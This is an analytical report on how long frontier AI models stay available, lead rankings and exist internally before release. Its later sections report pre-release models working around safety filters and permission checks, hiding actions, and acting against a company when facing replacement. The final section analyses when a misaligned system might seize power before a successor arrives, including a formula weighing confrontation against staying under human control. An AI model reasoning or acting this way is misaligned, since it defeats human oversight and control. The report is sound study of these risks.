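Google has the least predictable record. Google Cloud, its business cloud, announces a stable model's retirement date only after releasing the next stable version, and blocks new access one month before that date. Both stable versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro lasted exactly a year there. On the separate Gemini API, notice has ranged from more than three months to none. The dates below, and the day counts calculated from them, come from Google's changelog, Google Cloud's list and, for the most recent changes, Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*.

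| Model | Released | Notice | Withdrawn | Days available | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 18 February 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 481 | 103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 616 | 29 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 18 November 2025 | 26 February 2026 | 9 March 2026 | 111 | 11 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 56 | 0 |
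| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 (due) | 63 | 14 |

Google released Gemini 4 Argon through the API in October, calling it its most capable model, and announced its withdrawal seven weeks later. On 18 September, Google limited the Gemini 2.5 models, including 2.5 Pro, to existing users, but said that it was not deprecating them and would serve them until further notice. It gave that notice 45 days later.

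Google often withdraws a model by rerouting requests to a newer one. Requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, now go to Gemini 3.8 Flash and are billed at the newer model's prices. Google's customers may notice only that the answers have changed, whereas requests to a retired OpenAI or Anthropic model fail, so those customers find out at once.

### The same model can have several end dates

Many companies use OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through Microsoft's cloud, Azure, or through Bedrock, the AI service of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Both clouds set their own retirement dates for most models.

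Microsoft normally retires a generally available model 18 months after launch and closes it to new customers after 12. Customers get at least 60 days' notice, or 30 for a preview model, and cannot get an extension. Microsoft doesn't name the official replacement until 90 to 120 days before retirement. It says progress is so fast that a replacement chosen earlier might no longer be the best available when customers have to switch.

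Azure's standard period may be getting shorter. In a schedule from June 2026, Microsoft gives GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 the usual 18 months, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 only 12.

For models launched before 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* guarantees at least a year on Bedrock and at least six months' notice before a model is withdrawn. The developer may raise the price for the last three months of that notice. For newer models, AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months for most and 45 days for the rest.

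| Model | Developer's own API | Cloud | End date on the cloud | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 11 December 2026 | Azure | 16 October 2026 | 56 days earlier |
| GPT-5 | 11 December 2026 | Azure | 6 February 2027 | 57 days later |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 15 June 2026 | Bedrock | 14 October 2026 | 121 days later |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 November 2026 | Bedrock | 8 April 2027 | 129 days later |
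| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2026 | Bedrock | 8 January 2027 | 156 days later |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28 October 2025 | Bedrock, three Asian regions | 13 November 2026 | 381 days later |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept running in Seoul, Mumbai and Singapore for more than a year after Anthropic itself stopped serving it. Government customers can also get longer access. Microsoft plans to keep GPT-4.1 in its US government cloud until 14 October 2027, a year longer than on commercial Azure and nine months longer than OpenAI itself plans to offer it.

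Products built on a model can drop it before its developer does. GitHub removed Gemini 2.5 Pro from its coding assistant, Copilot, on 31 July 2026, four months before Google removed it from its API, according to GitHub's *Upcoming deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026).

### How much of its public life a model spends in first place

The share is the number of days in first place divided by the number of days from release to retirement. GPT-5 led for 61 days and will have been available for 491:

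61 / 491 = 0.124, or about 12%

The next table applies this to the 14 former leaders that have an end date. Most of OpenAI's dates before December 2026 come from *Deprecation notice*, a thread on its developer forum that reproduces the company's email to customers and a user's list of earlier shutdowns. The email is undated in the thread, but it announced shutdowns on 23 July and 23 October as coming "over the next three to six months", so OpenAI must have sent it around late April 2026.

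| Model | Released | Lost first place | Notice | Retired or due | Days available | Share in first place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | 29 Feb 2024 | not known | 26 Mar 2026 | 1,108 | 32% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 29 Feb 2024 | 9 Apr 2024 | 30 Jun 2025 | 5 Jan 2026 | 676 | 6% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 9 Apr 2024 | 13 May 2024 | about Apr 2026 | 23 Oct 2026 | 927 | 4% |
| GPT-4o (first version) | 13 May 2024 | 20 Jun 2024 | about Apr 2026 | 23 Oct 2026 | 893 | 4% |
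| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 Jun 2024 | 12 Sep 2024 | 13 Aug 2025 | 28 Oct 2025 | 495 | 17% |
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 17 Dec 2024 | not known | 27 Oct 2025 | 410 | 23% |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 25 Mar 2025 | about Apr 2026 | 23 Oct 2026 | 675 | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | 16 Apr 2025 | 2 Nov 2026 | 1 Dec 2026 | 616 | 4% |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 10 Jun 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 604 | 9% |
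| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 549 | 11% |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 7 Oct 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 491 | 12% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 18 Nov 2025 | 11 Jun 2026 | 11 Dec 2026 | 430 | 10% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 11 Dec 2025 | 26 Feb 2026 | 9 Mar 2026 | 111 | 21% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 5 Mar 2026 | 1 Oct 2026 | 1 Apr 2027 | 420 | 7% |

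A model can spend a large share of its lifetime in first place because it led for a long time or because it was withdrawn early. GPT-4 led for a year, which was almost a third of its lifetime. Gemini 3 Pro led for only 23 days, but that was 21% of its lifetime because Google withdrew it after less than four months.

GPT-4's entry is for the version OpenAI launched in March 2023. A second version, from June of that year, stayed on the API until 23 October 2026. Some form of the original GPT-4 was therefore available for 1,319 days (more than three and a half years), and its year in first place was 27% of that time.

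In the table, Claude 3 Opus's life is counted from its version date. Counting from its publication date, four days later, gives 672 days. The gap between the two dates is wider for other Claude models. Claude Opus 4's name contains the date 14 May 2025, but Anthropic released the model on 22 May, the date used in the next table. None of the models in that table led the ECI in the September data.

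| Model | Released | Notice | Retired or due | Days available |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 891 |
| GPT-4o (November 2024 version) | 20 Nov 2024 | 14 Oct 2026 | 14 Jan 2027 | 785 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 14 Apr 2026 | 15 Jun 2026 | 389 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Jun 2026 | 5 Aug 2026 | 365 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Sep 2026 | 30 Nov 2026 | 427 |
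| GPT-5.1 | 13 Nov 2025 | 1 Oct 2026 | 1 Apr 2027 | 504 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 Nov 2025 | 23 Nov 2026 | 22 Jan 2027 | 424 |

Developers have been withdrawing leading models sooner after release since early 2024, although the time models spend in the lead has not clearly shortened. OpenAI's leading models from 2023 and the first half of 2024 were publicly available for between 893 and 1,108 days. Its four from 2025 will have been available for between 430 and 604 days. Anthropic kept Claude 3 Opus available for 676 days, and its more recent Opus and Sonnet models for between 12 and 14 months.

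Part of this decline arises because only models with an end date are counted, and among recent releases the short-lived ones get an end date first. By mid-November 2026, OpenAI had not announced a shutdown date for GPT-5.2 Pro, released in December 2025. If OpenAI gives the six months' notice it promised, the model will last more than 500 days, longer than GPT-5. The lifespans of OpenAI's models may therefore have settled at around a year and a half.

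### Consumer products usually drop models sooner

OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. The model had been out for 118 days, but software developers can use it through the API for a total of 504 days. GPT-5 lasted 190 days for most ChatGPT users and 491 days on the API.

Some older models stayed in ChatGPT for longer. In May 2026, OpenAI gave users 90 days' notice that it would remove o3 from ChatGPT on 26 August, and 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5. By then only paying users could select either model, and only through a settings menu. Models usually leave ChatGPT before they leave the API, but GPT-4.5's preview left the API in July 2025, almost a year before the model left ChatGPT.

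People who use only the chatbot therefore see models added and withdrawn about as often as the ECI changes leader, or a little less often. A company that builds on the API can keep using one model through many changes of leader. Between GPT-5's release and its shutdown, at least eight later models take first place on the ECI.

### What survives retirement

Developers retire models mainly to free computing capacity. Each available model needs chips that hold its weights, even when few people use it. Anthropic says the cost and complexity of offering models publicly grow roughly in proportion to the number of models served. Storing weights without running them is far cheaper, and Anthropic describes its promise to preserve them as a small, low-cost step.

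Besides storing a model's weights, Anthropic promises to interview the model before or after its retirement about its development and use, and to record any preferences it expresses about future models. The company keeps the transcripts with the weights but doesn't commit to acting on the preferences. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were broadly neutral about its retirement and included requests for a standard interview process and for more help for users attached to a particular model. Anthropic adopted both.

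*Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (thezvi) says the company's commitment went further than anything at other AI companies, but that the public still needed a practical way to use old models.

Claude 3 Opus is the first model that Anthropic kept available after retiring it. It stayed on Anthropic's chatbot site for all paying users, and developers could request API access, which Anthropic said it would grant liberally. The model expressed interest in continuing to write during its retirement interview, so Anthropic gave it a newsletter with a weekly essay for at least three months. Staff review the essays and post them by hand. The retirement date in the table therefore marks the end of general API access, but the model has kept running.

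Large customers may be able to arrange private access to a model after it is retired. OpenAI says some developers can pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown date, and AWS allows for private agreements between a customer and a model's developer. Neither company publishes a list of these arrangements, so outsiders cannot tell how many retired models are still running.

Customised copies can also run for longer. Many companies fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. OpenAI shuts these versions down together with the original, but Microsoft will run fine-tuned copies of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o on Azure until 1 October 2027, more than eight months after OpenAI's own shutdown.

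### Models that nobody can withdraw

Developers cannot recall copies of a model's weights once they have published them. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B came within a point of first place on the ECI in July 2024. AWS removed it from Bedrock on 7 July 2026, and Microsoft had scheduled its removal for June, but anyone who has the weights and enough chips can still run it.

*Ollama in the Wild* (2026) provides some evidence of how long such copies stay in use. Ollama is a program for running open-weight models on one's own computer. Some owners leave their Ollama servers open to the internet, often by mistake. The study counted the models on these servers for 362 days from February 2025 and recorded 18.7 million observations.

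The most common model changed quickly at first. From July 2025 it was the same every month: a version of SmolLM2 with 135 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards and nowhere near the frontier. Thousands of less common models also stayed visible. The Ollama program itself followed a similar pattern. Its most common version kept up with new releases until September 2025, but afterwards old versions made up much of the total.

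These figures show that copies persist, but they don't measure how much people use them. A server can hold a model for months without receiving a request. Exposed servers may also be unusually neglected, since a careful owner would have restricted access to them. No open-weight model has led the ECI since GPT-4, so developers can still switch off every model that has held first place in that time, at least on their own servers.

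### How quickly people move to newer models

Some users switch to a new model within weeks of its release. OpenRouter lets customers send requests to many developers' models through one account, so switching takes little effort. *Demand for LLMs* (2025) examined three releases there and found that use of each new model jumped at launch and levelled off within a few weeks.

Those users came from different places. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took most of its use from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and little from other companies' models. Gemini 2.0 soon had more use than any model it was compared with. At least one release attracted new use without an obvious fall in the use of other models. A better model can therefore grow quickly while the model it overtook keeps most of its customers.

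Most customers leave a model within several months. On OpenRouter, between just under 10% and about 40% of a model's users were still active five months after they started using it, depending on the model and when they started. Tunguz (2026), an investor who writes about software, compares this with about 80% for Facebook and Instagram and roughly 90% for business software, though the last number is an assumption.

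The comparison makes AI companies look worse at keeping customers than they are, because someone who moves from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet counts as lost to the first model but is still paying Anthropic. The figures are useful, however, for measuring how long people stay with one model. In the most loyal groups, two fifths of users remain with the same model after five months, which is about three times the typical lead on the ECI.

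OpenRouter's customers probably switch models faster than most, because the service is designed to make switching easy. A hospital or bank that has tested its software with one model has good reason to delay switching. When OpenAI announced the 2026 shutdowns, one customer in *Deprecation notice* objected that many people had spent a lot of time fine-tuning models they would soon lose. Another post listed Mistral models, Chinese models and open-source models as better options than fine-tuning with OpenAI again.

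Scientists move on from older models even more slowly. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (2026) measured how the use of language models in research rises and falls after their release. Use grew for three to four years for models released before 2020, but peaked within one to two years for those released after 2022. Some of this change may reflect the study's timing, because a model released in 2024 had not yet had time to peak in its third year.

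Even the shorter period is long compared with the time current models stay available. Anthropic now retires most of its large models after 12 to 14 months. A research group may therefore lose access to a model while scientists are still using it more and more, and other groups can then no longer repeat the first group's experiments. Anthropic lists this among the downsides of retiring models.

### GPT-4o's two removals from ChatGPT

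GPT-4o is the best-known case of users objecting to a model's withdrawal. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in August 2025, when it released GPT-5. GPT-4o had lost the top spot on the ECI more than a year earlier, and GPT-5 scored about 21 points higher. Many users still wanted GPT-4o back, and OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers.

OpenAI reported that these users needed time to move creative work to another model and that they preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style, reasons that had little to do with capability. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes that style as complacent and people-pleasing, but also reports that some people had become attached to the model.

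OpenAI then tried to make its newer models suit users who preferred GPT-4o by giving GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more personality and adding controls for traits such as warmth and enthusiasm. On 29 January 2026, it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February, 15 days later. By then, according to OpenAI, only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day.

OpenAI's figure of 0.1% amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million who use ChatGPT in a day. Only paying subscribers could select GPT-4o, so if the figure includes people on the free version, the share among those who had the choice must have been higher. Even so, nearly everyone had moved to newer models, whether by preference or because ChatGPT offered those first.

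The second removal was gradual. According to OpenAI, business and education customers could use GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, and old conversations continued with GPT-5.3 or GPT-5.4. ChatGPT's voice and image features kept using models with a base similar to GPT-4o's.

On 31 March 2026, Microsoft automatically upgraded standard Azure installations of the first two versions of GPT-4o to GPT-5.1, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT 20 days earlier. OpenAI's API kept the first version of GPT-4o until October. The last two versions are due to shut down on 14 January 2027, two years and eight months after the model's launch and 11 months after its second removal from ChatGPT.

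## How long do models exist before the public can use them?

Developers have working versions of their models for weeks or months before releasing them. In the best-documented cases, the wait lasted three to seven months, and some of the strongest models of 2026 have no planned release. Every lead measured so far starts on the release date, so it excludes this earlier period.

Staff can use a model before its training ends, because developers save copies, known as snapshots, during training. A company may use an early snapshot while it trains and tests later ones. The hidden period runs from that first internal use to public release. Companies rarely publish the date of first use, so most estimates start from another event, such as the end of training or a public demonstration.

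### Dated cases since GPT-4

GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, according to its system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model. OpenAI released the model on 14 March 2023, 195 to 225 days later, depending on which day in August training ended. OpenAI's *GPT-4* (2023) says the company spent six months making the model safer and more aligned. That work probably included further training, so the model released in March may have differed from the one that existed in August.

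OpenAI published results for o3 on 20 December 2024 and released the model 117 days later, on 16 April 2025, according to Epoch AI's data. The model must have existed for longer than that before its release, because OpenAI needed a working version to produce the results.

Claude Mythos Preview is the only one of these models with a published date for its first internal use. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), staff got an early version on 24 February 2026. The model had shown signs of unusually strong capabilities during training, so before giving staff access, Anthropic spent 24 hours testing whether it might damage the company's own systems, the first time it had held such a review. On 7 April, 42 days after the first internal use, Anthropic announced access for a small group of partners that maintain important software. It decided against a general release, largely because the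 model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws.

The public got a comparable model on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic describes as modestly better than Mythos Preview on tests of autonomous work. Anthropic's staff had access to a model of roughly this level 105 days before the public did. Mythos Preview was never on general sale, and Anthropic deprecated it on the day Fable 5 came out.

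Claude Fable 5.1 existed for at most 92 days before its public release on 1 September, unless staff had used an earlier version with older data. Its training data run to June 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, so it cannot have existed before then. For GPT-6 Astra, which came out on 3 September, we know only that the period was at least 20 days. On 14 August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that OpenAI was slowing Astra's release because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities.

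| Model | Earliest documented date | Public release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of training, August 2022 | 14 March 2023 | 195 to 225 |
| o3 | Results published, 20 December 2024 | 16 April 2025 | 117 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | First internal use, 24 February 2026 | None (Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026) | 105 to Fable 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | End of training data, June 2026 | 1 September 2026 | at most 92 |
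| GPT-6 Astra | Reported delay, 14 August 2026 | 3 September 2026 | at least 20 |

The table can't show whether hidden periods have shrunk since GPT-4. The waits seem to get shorter down the table, but there are only five of them, and they are measured from different starting events.

### What models do before release

Models do real work before the public can use them. In a passage quoted in *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, Anthropic reports using the model "quite broadly", often with more freedom and less human supervision than earlier models, because it had seemed unusually reliable. On rare occasions the model took reckless steps to finish a difficult task, and a few times an earlier version seemed to hide what it had done.

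Anthropic found similar behaviour when it monitored Fable 5.1 before release. The model sometimes worked around safety filters or broken permission checks, and very rarely started helper agents with their permission checks turned off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of monitored outputs. All were attempts to complete the user's task, and Anthropic found no sign of a long-term plan to deceive anyone.

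First impressions from inside a company can be misleading, though. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes Anthropic on the first weeks with Mythos Preview, when staff credited the model with several major research contributions. Those claims did not hold up when the company investigated them.

An unreleased model can also have large effects beyond its developer. Epoch AI found that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly count before Mythos. Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview to find such flaws since at least April. Fable 5 was available for only a few days that month before the government forced its withdrawal, so its public use can explain little of the rise. Other public models may have contributed.

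### Equal delays leave the gaps unchanged

A model's release date is the date of its first internal use plus its hidden period. Subtracting the older model's release date from the newer one's gives:

public gap = internal gap + (newer model's hidden period − older model's hidden period)

If the wait is the same for both models, the term in brackets is zero and the two gaps are equal. In this invented example, staff start using model B 50 days after model A.

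| | First internal use | Days held back | Public release | Days after A's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 January | 90 | 1 April | |
| Model B, same delay | 20 February | 90 | 21 May | 50 |
| Model B, longer delay | 20 February | 120 | 20 June | 80 |
| Model B, shorter delay | 20 February | 60 | 21 April | 20 |

If both models had the same delay, whether 90 days or 900, their public releases would still be 50 days apart. The public gap differs from the internal gap only when the delay changes from one model to the next. In the last two rows, the internal gap is still 50 days, but the public gap would be 80 days in one and 20 in the other.

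OpenAI's o1 and o3 are a real pair with enough dates, if a model's publication date stands in for its first internal use. Those dates are only 15 days apart in Epoch AI's data, but the scored versions followed after 12 and 117 days:

15 + (117 − 12) = 120 days

Most of the public gap therefore came from the longer wait for o3. This is why o1's lead shrank so much in the earlier test that used publication dates.

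Over a long series of models, most of these changes cancel out, because each hidden period lengthens one gap and shortens the next. Only the first and last hidden periods affect the average. From GPT-4 to Claude Fable 5, the ECI lead changed 17 times in 1,183 days, or once every 70 days. Suppose the hidden period fell from 210 days for GPT-4 to 105 for Fable 5. The same models would then have entered internal use an average of 76 days apart:

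(1,183 + 210 − 105) / 17 ≈ 76 days

Halving the hidden period over three years would therefore have changed the average by only six days. The public record gives a fairly good estimate of the average pace inside companies, but a poor one of how long any one model led.

Models can also be released in a different order from the one in which developers began using them internally. If one developer waits five months to release a model and another waits one, the first may appear to be catching up even if it had the better model all along. Anthropic was using Mythos Preview internally before OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Pro or GPT-5.5 Pro, both of which later led the ECI. Nobody outside OpenAI knows when its staff began using those two, so it is unknown which of the three models was in use first.

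### The successor may already be at work

A model may have been in use for months before its public lead begins. o3 had led for 55 days when o3-pro ended its lead, but it had existed for at least 172 days. A model that ranks first among public models may also no longer be its developer's best.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Its staff were using Mythos Preview, which the company calls "significantly more capable", 19 days later. METR published its first result for Mythos Preview on 8 May, so Opus 4.6 kept METR's public record for 73 days after Anthropic began using a stronger model.

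Anthropic also had an internal system in use that summer, while Fable 5 was first on the ECI. Its August risk report says staff used this system, called Model 2, heavily for coding, agentic work and producing data. The report covers the period to 15 July, so Model 2 was in use within 36 days of Fable 5's release. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi reports that Model 2 scored 62.8% on a test of how well a model could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%, so the test does not rank models in quite the same order as broader measures do.

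Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2. It told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models for internal use only. The risk report describes Model 2's improvement as smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos. Thezvi suggests that the model may be too specialised for general use, or that Anthropic may consider it too dangerous or too likely to help competitors.

By late August, Anthropic had a research model that was apparently stronger than Fable 5.1, its next public release. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) reports that "an internal, general-purpose research model" sped up more than 30 biology programs about fourfold on average, in just under four weeks. Anthropic published this on 17 September, so the work must have begun by about 21 August, before Fable 5.1 was released. Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1, had sped up seven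 such programs by up to 2.5 times. The comparison isn't a controlled test, since Anthropic may have put more effort into the second project.

An internal Anthropic model also made one of the year's main discoveries in computer science. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refutes two long-standing assumptions about how quickly computers can solve certain basic problems. Claude found the key algorithm, and the two computer scientists simplified and strengthened it. Anthropic had shared the result with them in September under a confidentiality agreement, so the model existed weeks before the public could read about it. Claude Fable 5.2 came out on 9 November, but it isn't known whether it is the internal model, a descendant of it or something else.

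The gap may have grown since then. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cites more than two dozen sources who described unreleased models at both companies as far more powerful than the public ones. Fable 5.2 was then 15 days old. The sources are anonymous and gave no scores, but an unreleased version of Claude had by then proved the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years.

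According to Mills, employees at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal permanently. If the companies did this, the leading public model could stay in first place for a year while much stronger models replaced each other internally, so a long public lead would no longer be evidence of slow progress.

Safety problems can also lengthen the wait, even when a developer hasn't decided to keep a model internal. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes how the company paused some higher-risk training of pre-release models for several weeks while it built better monitoring. By the formula, a delay like this adds to the public gap only if it affects the newer model more than the older one.

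### What outsiders can see

Governments can see some models before the public can. A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to the Lawfare article cited earlier. That is less than a third of the 105 days between Mythos Preview's first internal use and the release of Fable 5. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, so the public can't tell which models have been covered.

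If the framework delayed every release by 30 days, the first model affected would come out a month late, but the time between later releases would stay the same. The framework might cause no delay if officials test a model while the developer is still running its own tests.

Anthropic says it is subject to California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The California law requires large developers to publish a report on a new frontier model by the time they release it. They must also regularly send a state agency summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, which the state does not have to make public. In the EU, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the computing threshold for "systemic risk", which can happen before release. The AI Act mainly covers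 models that developers put on the EU market, so it may not cover a model that an American company uses only internally.

The public depends largely on what developers choose to disclose. Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, according to its *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). The latest came out on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which was 30 days after the end of the period it covers. A model that enters internal use just after a report's cut-off date could therefore go undisclosed for four to seven months, unless Anthropic released it or wrote about it sooner. Mythos Preview narrowly missed a report in this way, as it was first used internally on 24 February, apparently the day Anthropic published its previous risk report, in which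 the most capable model was Opus 4.6.

Outside evaluators see more, but they can't always share it. METR had access to a private version of the August report and other internal data when it examined AI's contribution to research at Anthropic. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers move faster.

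METR's judgement of the July models also came late. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. The review came out on 5 November, 113 days after the date it covers. By then Fable 5 had lost first place, and GPT-6 Astra would lose it four days later.

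Elected officials have also had trouble getting answers. After Anthropic disclosed several cybersecurity incidents in July, Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives, asked the company how often in the past year its internally deployed models had acted outside their authorised computing environments, and whether it had told anyone about it. Anthropic replied on 24 August but, according to Casar's next letter, did not address either question.

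## Why would being overtaken limit what a misaligned system could do?

A model that loses first place is as capable as it was the day before, and its developer usually keeps it running for more than a year. If losing first place limits what a misaligned system can do, the reason has to lie in the newer model's goals and in what that model changes around the older one. The argument has four premises:

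1. The older system has lasting goals, which still matter to it after the successor arrives.
2. The successor will not share those goals.
3. The successor, or defences that people build with its help, will lower the older system's own chances of success.
4. The older system cannot carry its influence forward, for instance by shaping the successor or by running again later.

Success here means gaining lasting influence that the developer did not intend. If all four premises hold, the older system's goals have better prospects before the successor arrives than afterwards, and the time until then is a window. Comparing two quantities shows how much work each premise does:

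prospects if it acts now = its chance of success now

prospects if it waits = its own chance later + (successor's chance × overlap in goals)

The overlap is 0 if the successor's success would not advance the older system's goals at all and 1 if it would fully achieve them. In this invented example, the older system has a 2% chance of success now and a 0.5% chance later, and the successor has a 20% chance.

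| Assumption | Acting now | Waiting | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four premises hold | 2% | 0.5% | The goals do better if the system acts before the successor arrives |
| The goals do not last | 0% | 0% | The system loses power, but has no goals left for this to harm |
| The successor shares nine tenths of the goals | 2% | 18.5% | The system loses power, but its goals gain |
| The successor does not get in the way, and the system's own chance rises to 5% | 2% | 5% | The system loses only its rank, and time is on its side |
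| The system shapes the successor enough for an overlap of one fifth | 2% | 4.5% | The system loses power, but its influence survives |

Dropping any one premise eliminates the window. In this example, the successor is so much stronger that an overlap of only 7.5% would make waiting as good as acting, so small disagreements about shared goals and influence matter a great deal.

A misaligned system could also cooperate with people in return for something it values, an option that the comparison between acting and waiting leaves out. The four premises don't establish whether cooperating would serve the system better than acting or waiting.

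### Three conclusions from the same worry

The best-known discussions of replacement agree that it threatens an early system's goals, but they disagree about what the system would then do.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) asks when a model would have reason to scheme, meaning to perform well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Even if a model's values survive its own training, they may not last until some model has a real opportunity to act on them. In Carlsmith's example, GPT-6 wants to make "data structure X" but can't escape human control, and the first model that can is GPT-8, two years later. GPT-6's good behaviour in training may preserve its own goal, but GPT-8 won't inherit that goal unless GPT-6 can influence GPT-7's goals and GPT-7 can then influence GPT-8's.

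If each of those steps had a 50% chance of working, the goal would reach GPT-8 25% of the time. With five steps, the figure would be 3%. Carlsmith uses the example to show that early models may have less reason to scheme, but does not conclude that GPT-6 would hurry.

Stastny, Järviniemi and Shlegeris (2025), in Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, argue that an "early" misaligned AI might accept a deal with humans. They call a misaligned AI early if it has at most a 1% chance of ending up with significant control of the future, including through a successor loyal to it. Such an AI should also expect more capable successors to make it obsolete. To keep much influence, it would need a later model to gain power and be willing to further its goals. Neither is likely, so it may have no good alternative to a deal.

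Their opening story is set in 2028. A misaligned model called CoCo-Q is already at work in March, and its successor, CoCo-R, arrives in December and eventually takes over. CoCo-Q has at least nine months but never attempts a takeover, because no opportunity is worth the risk. They propose a deal in which the developer would give money to a foundation that serves the model's interests, and in return the model would reveal its misalignment and stop undermining safety work.

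The claim that AIs might move early is usually credited to Greenblatt, from the 80,000 Hours interview that supplied the estimate of 20-fold faster progress. But it was the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, who directly stated the replacement argument, that models might expect to be replaced by others with different goals and so might act before they lost the chance. Greenblatt answered that the strongest reasons to act early were worries about other AIs, the prospect of people mounting an effective response, and impatience. The first of these includes replacement, but also covers rival systems that already exist.

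Anthropic also tested how models react to the prospect of replacement in June 2025, by giving them access to a fictional company's emails (*I must delete the evidence*, 2026). A model could learn from the emails that an AI with different goals was going to replace it, or that the company was changing its strategy. Models sometimes acted against the company when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Since a conflict of goals could lead to this behavior on its own, the test is weak evidence that a deadline in particular changes what models do.

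### Do the system's goals last long enough?

A model that cares only about its current task loses nothing when a successor arrives. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that wants gold coins over the next six months but will have no opportunity to escape for at least a year, so it has no reason to plan for one. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* sets the stricter condition that a system's goals must extend far enough into the future for its plan to succeed and for it to then use the power it has gained.

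*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (Saklakov, 2026) uses a simple mathematical model to show how much an AI's patience matters. At each step, the AI receives one unit of reward if it is running, and people shut it down with probability p. It can also permanently remove the threat of shutdown at a one-off cost C. The discount factor γ, which measures the AI's patience, is the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward now.

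value of staying under human control = 1 / (1 − γ(1 − p))

value of confronting humans = γ / (1 − γ) − C

With a discount factor (γ) of 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step, staying under control is worth about 50 units to the AI, and confrontation is worth 99 minus any penalty for confronting. Confrontation is better if the penalty is less than about 49 units. With γ at 0.9 and the same chance of shutdown, staying under control is worth 9.2 units and confrontation is worth 9 minus the penalty, so the AI would stay under control even if there were no penalty. The AI with the lower γ faces the same risk of shutdown, but it discounts later rewards too heavily for removing that risk to be worthwhile.

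Saklakov assumes that confrontation always succeeds and that the AI's situation never changes. Under these assumptions, the AI's best choice is to act at once or never. The model can show why lasting goals matter, but not how a successor's arrival would change the decision.

### Does a successor lower the older system's chances?

A successor could lower the older system's chances by competing with it or helping people defend against it. Carlsmith describes a model from a second-tier developer that expects to survive until a general AI uprising. By then, so many AIs with different values may be competing for power that the model gets only a small share, or none. If the successor is aligned, people could use it for safety research and to build defences.

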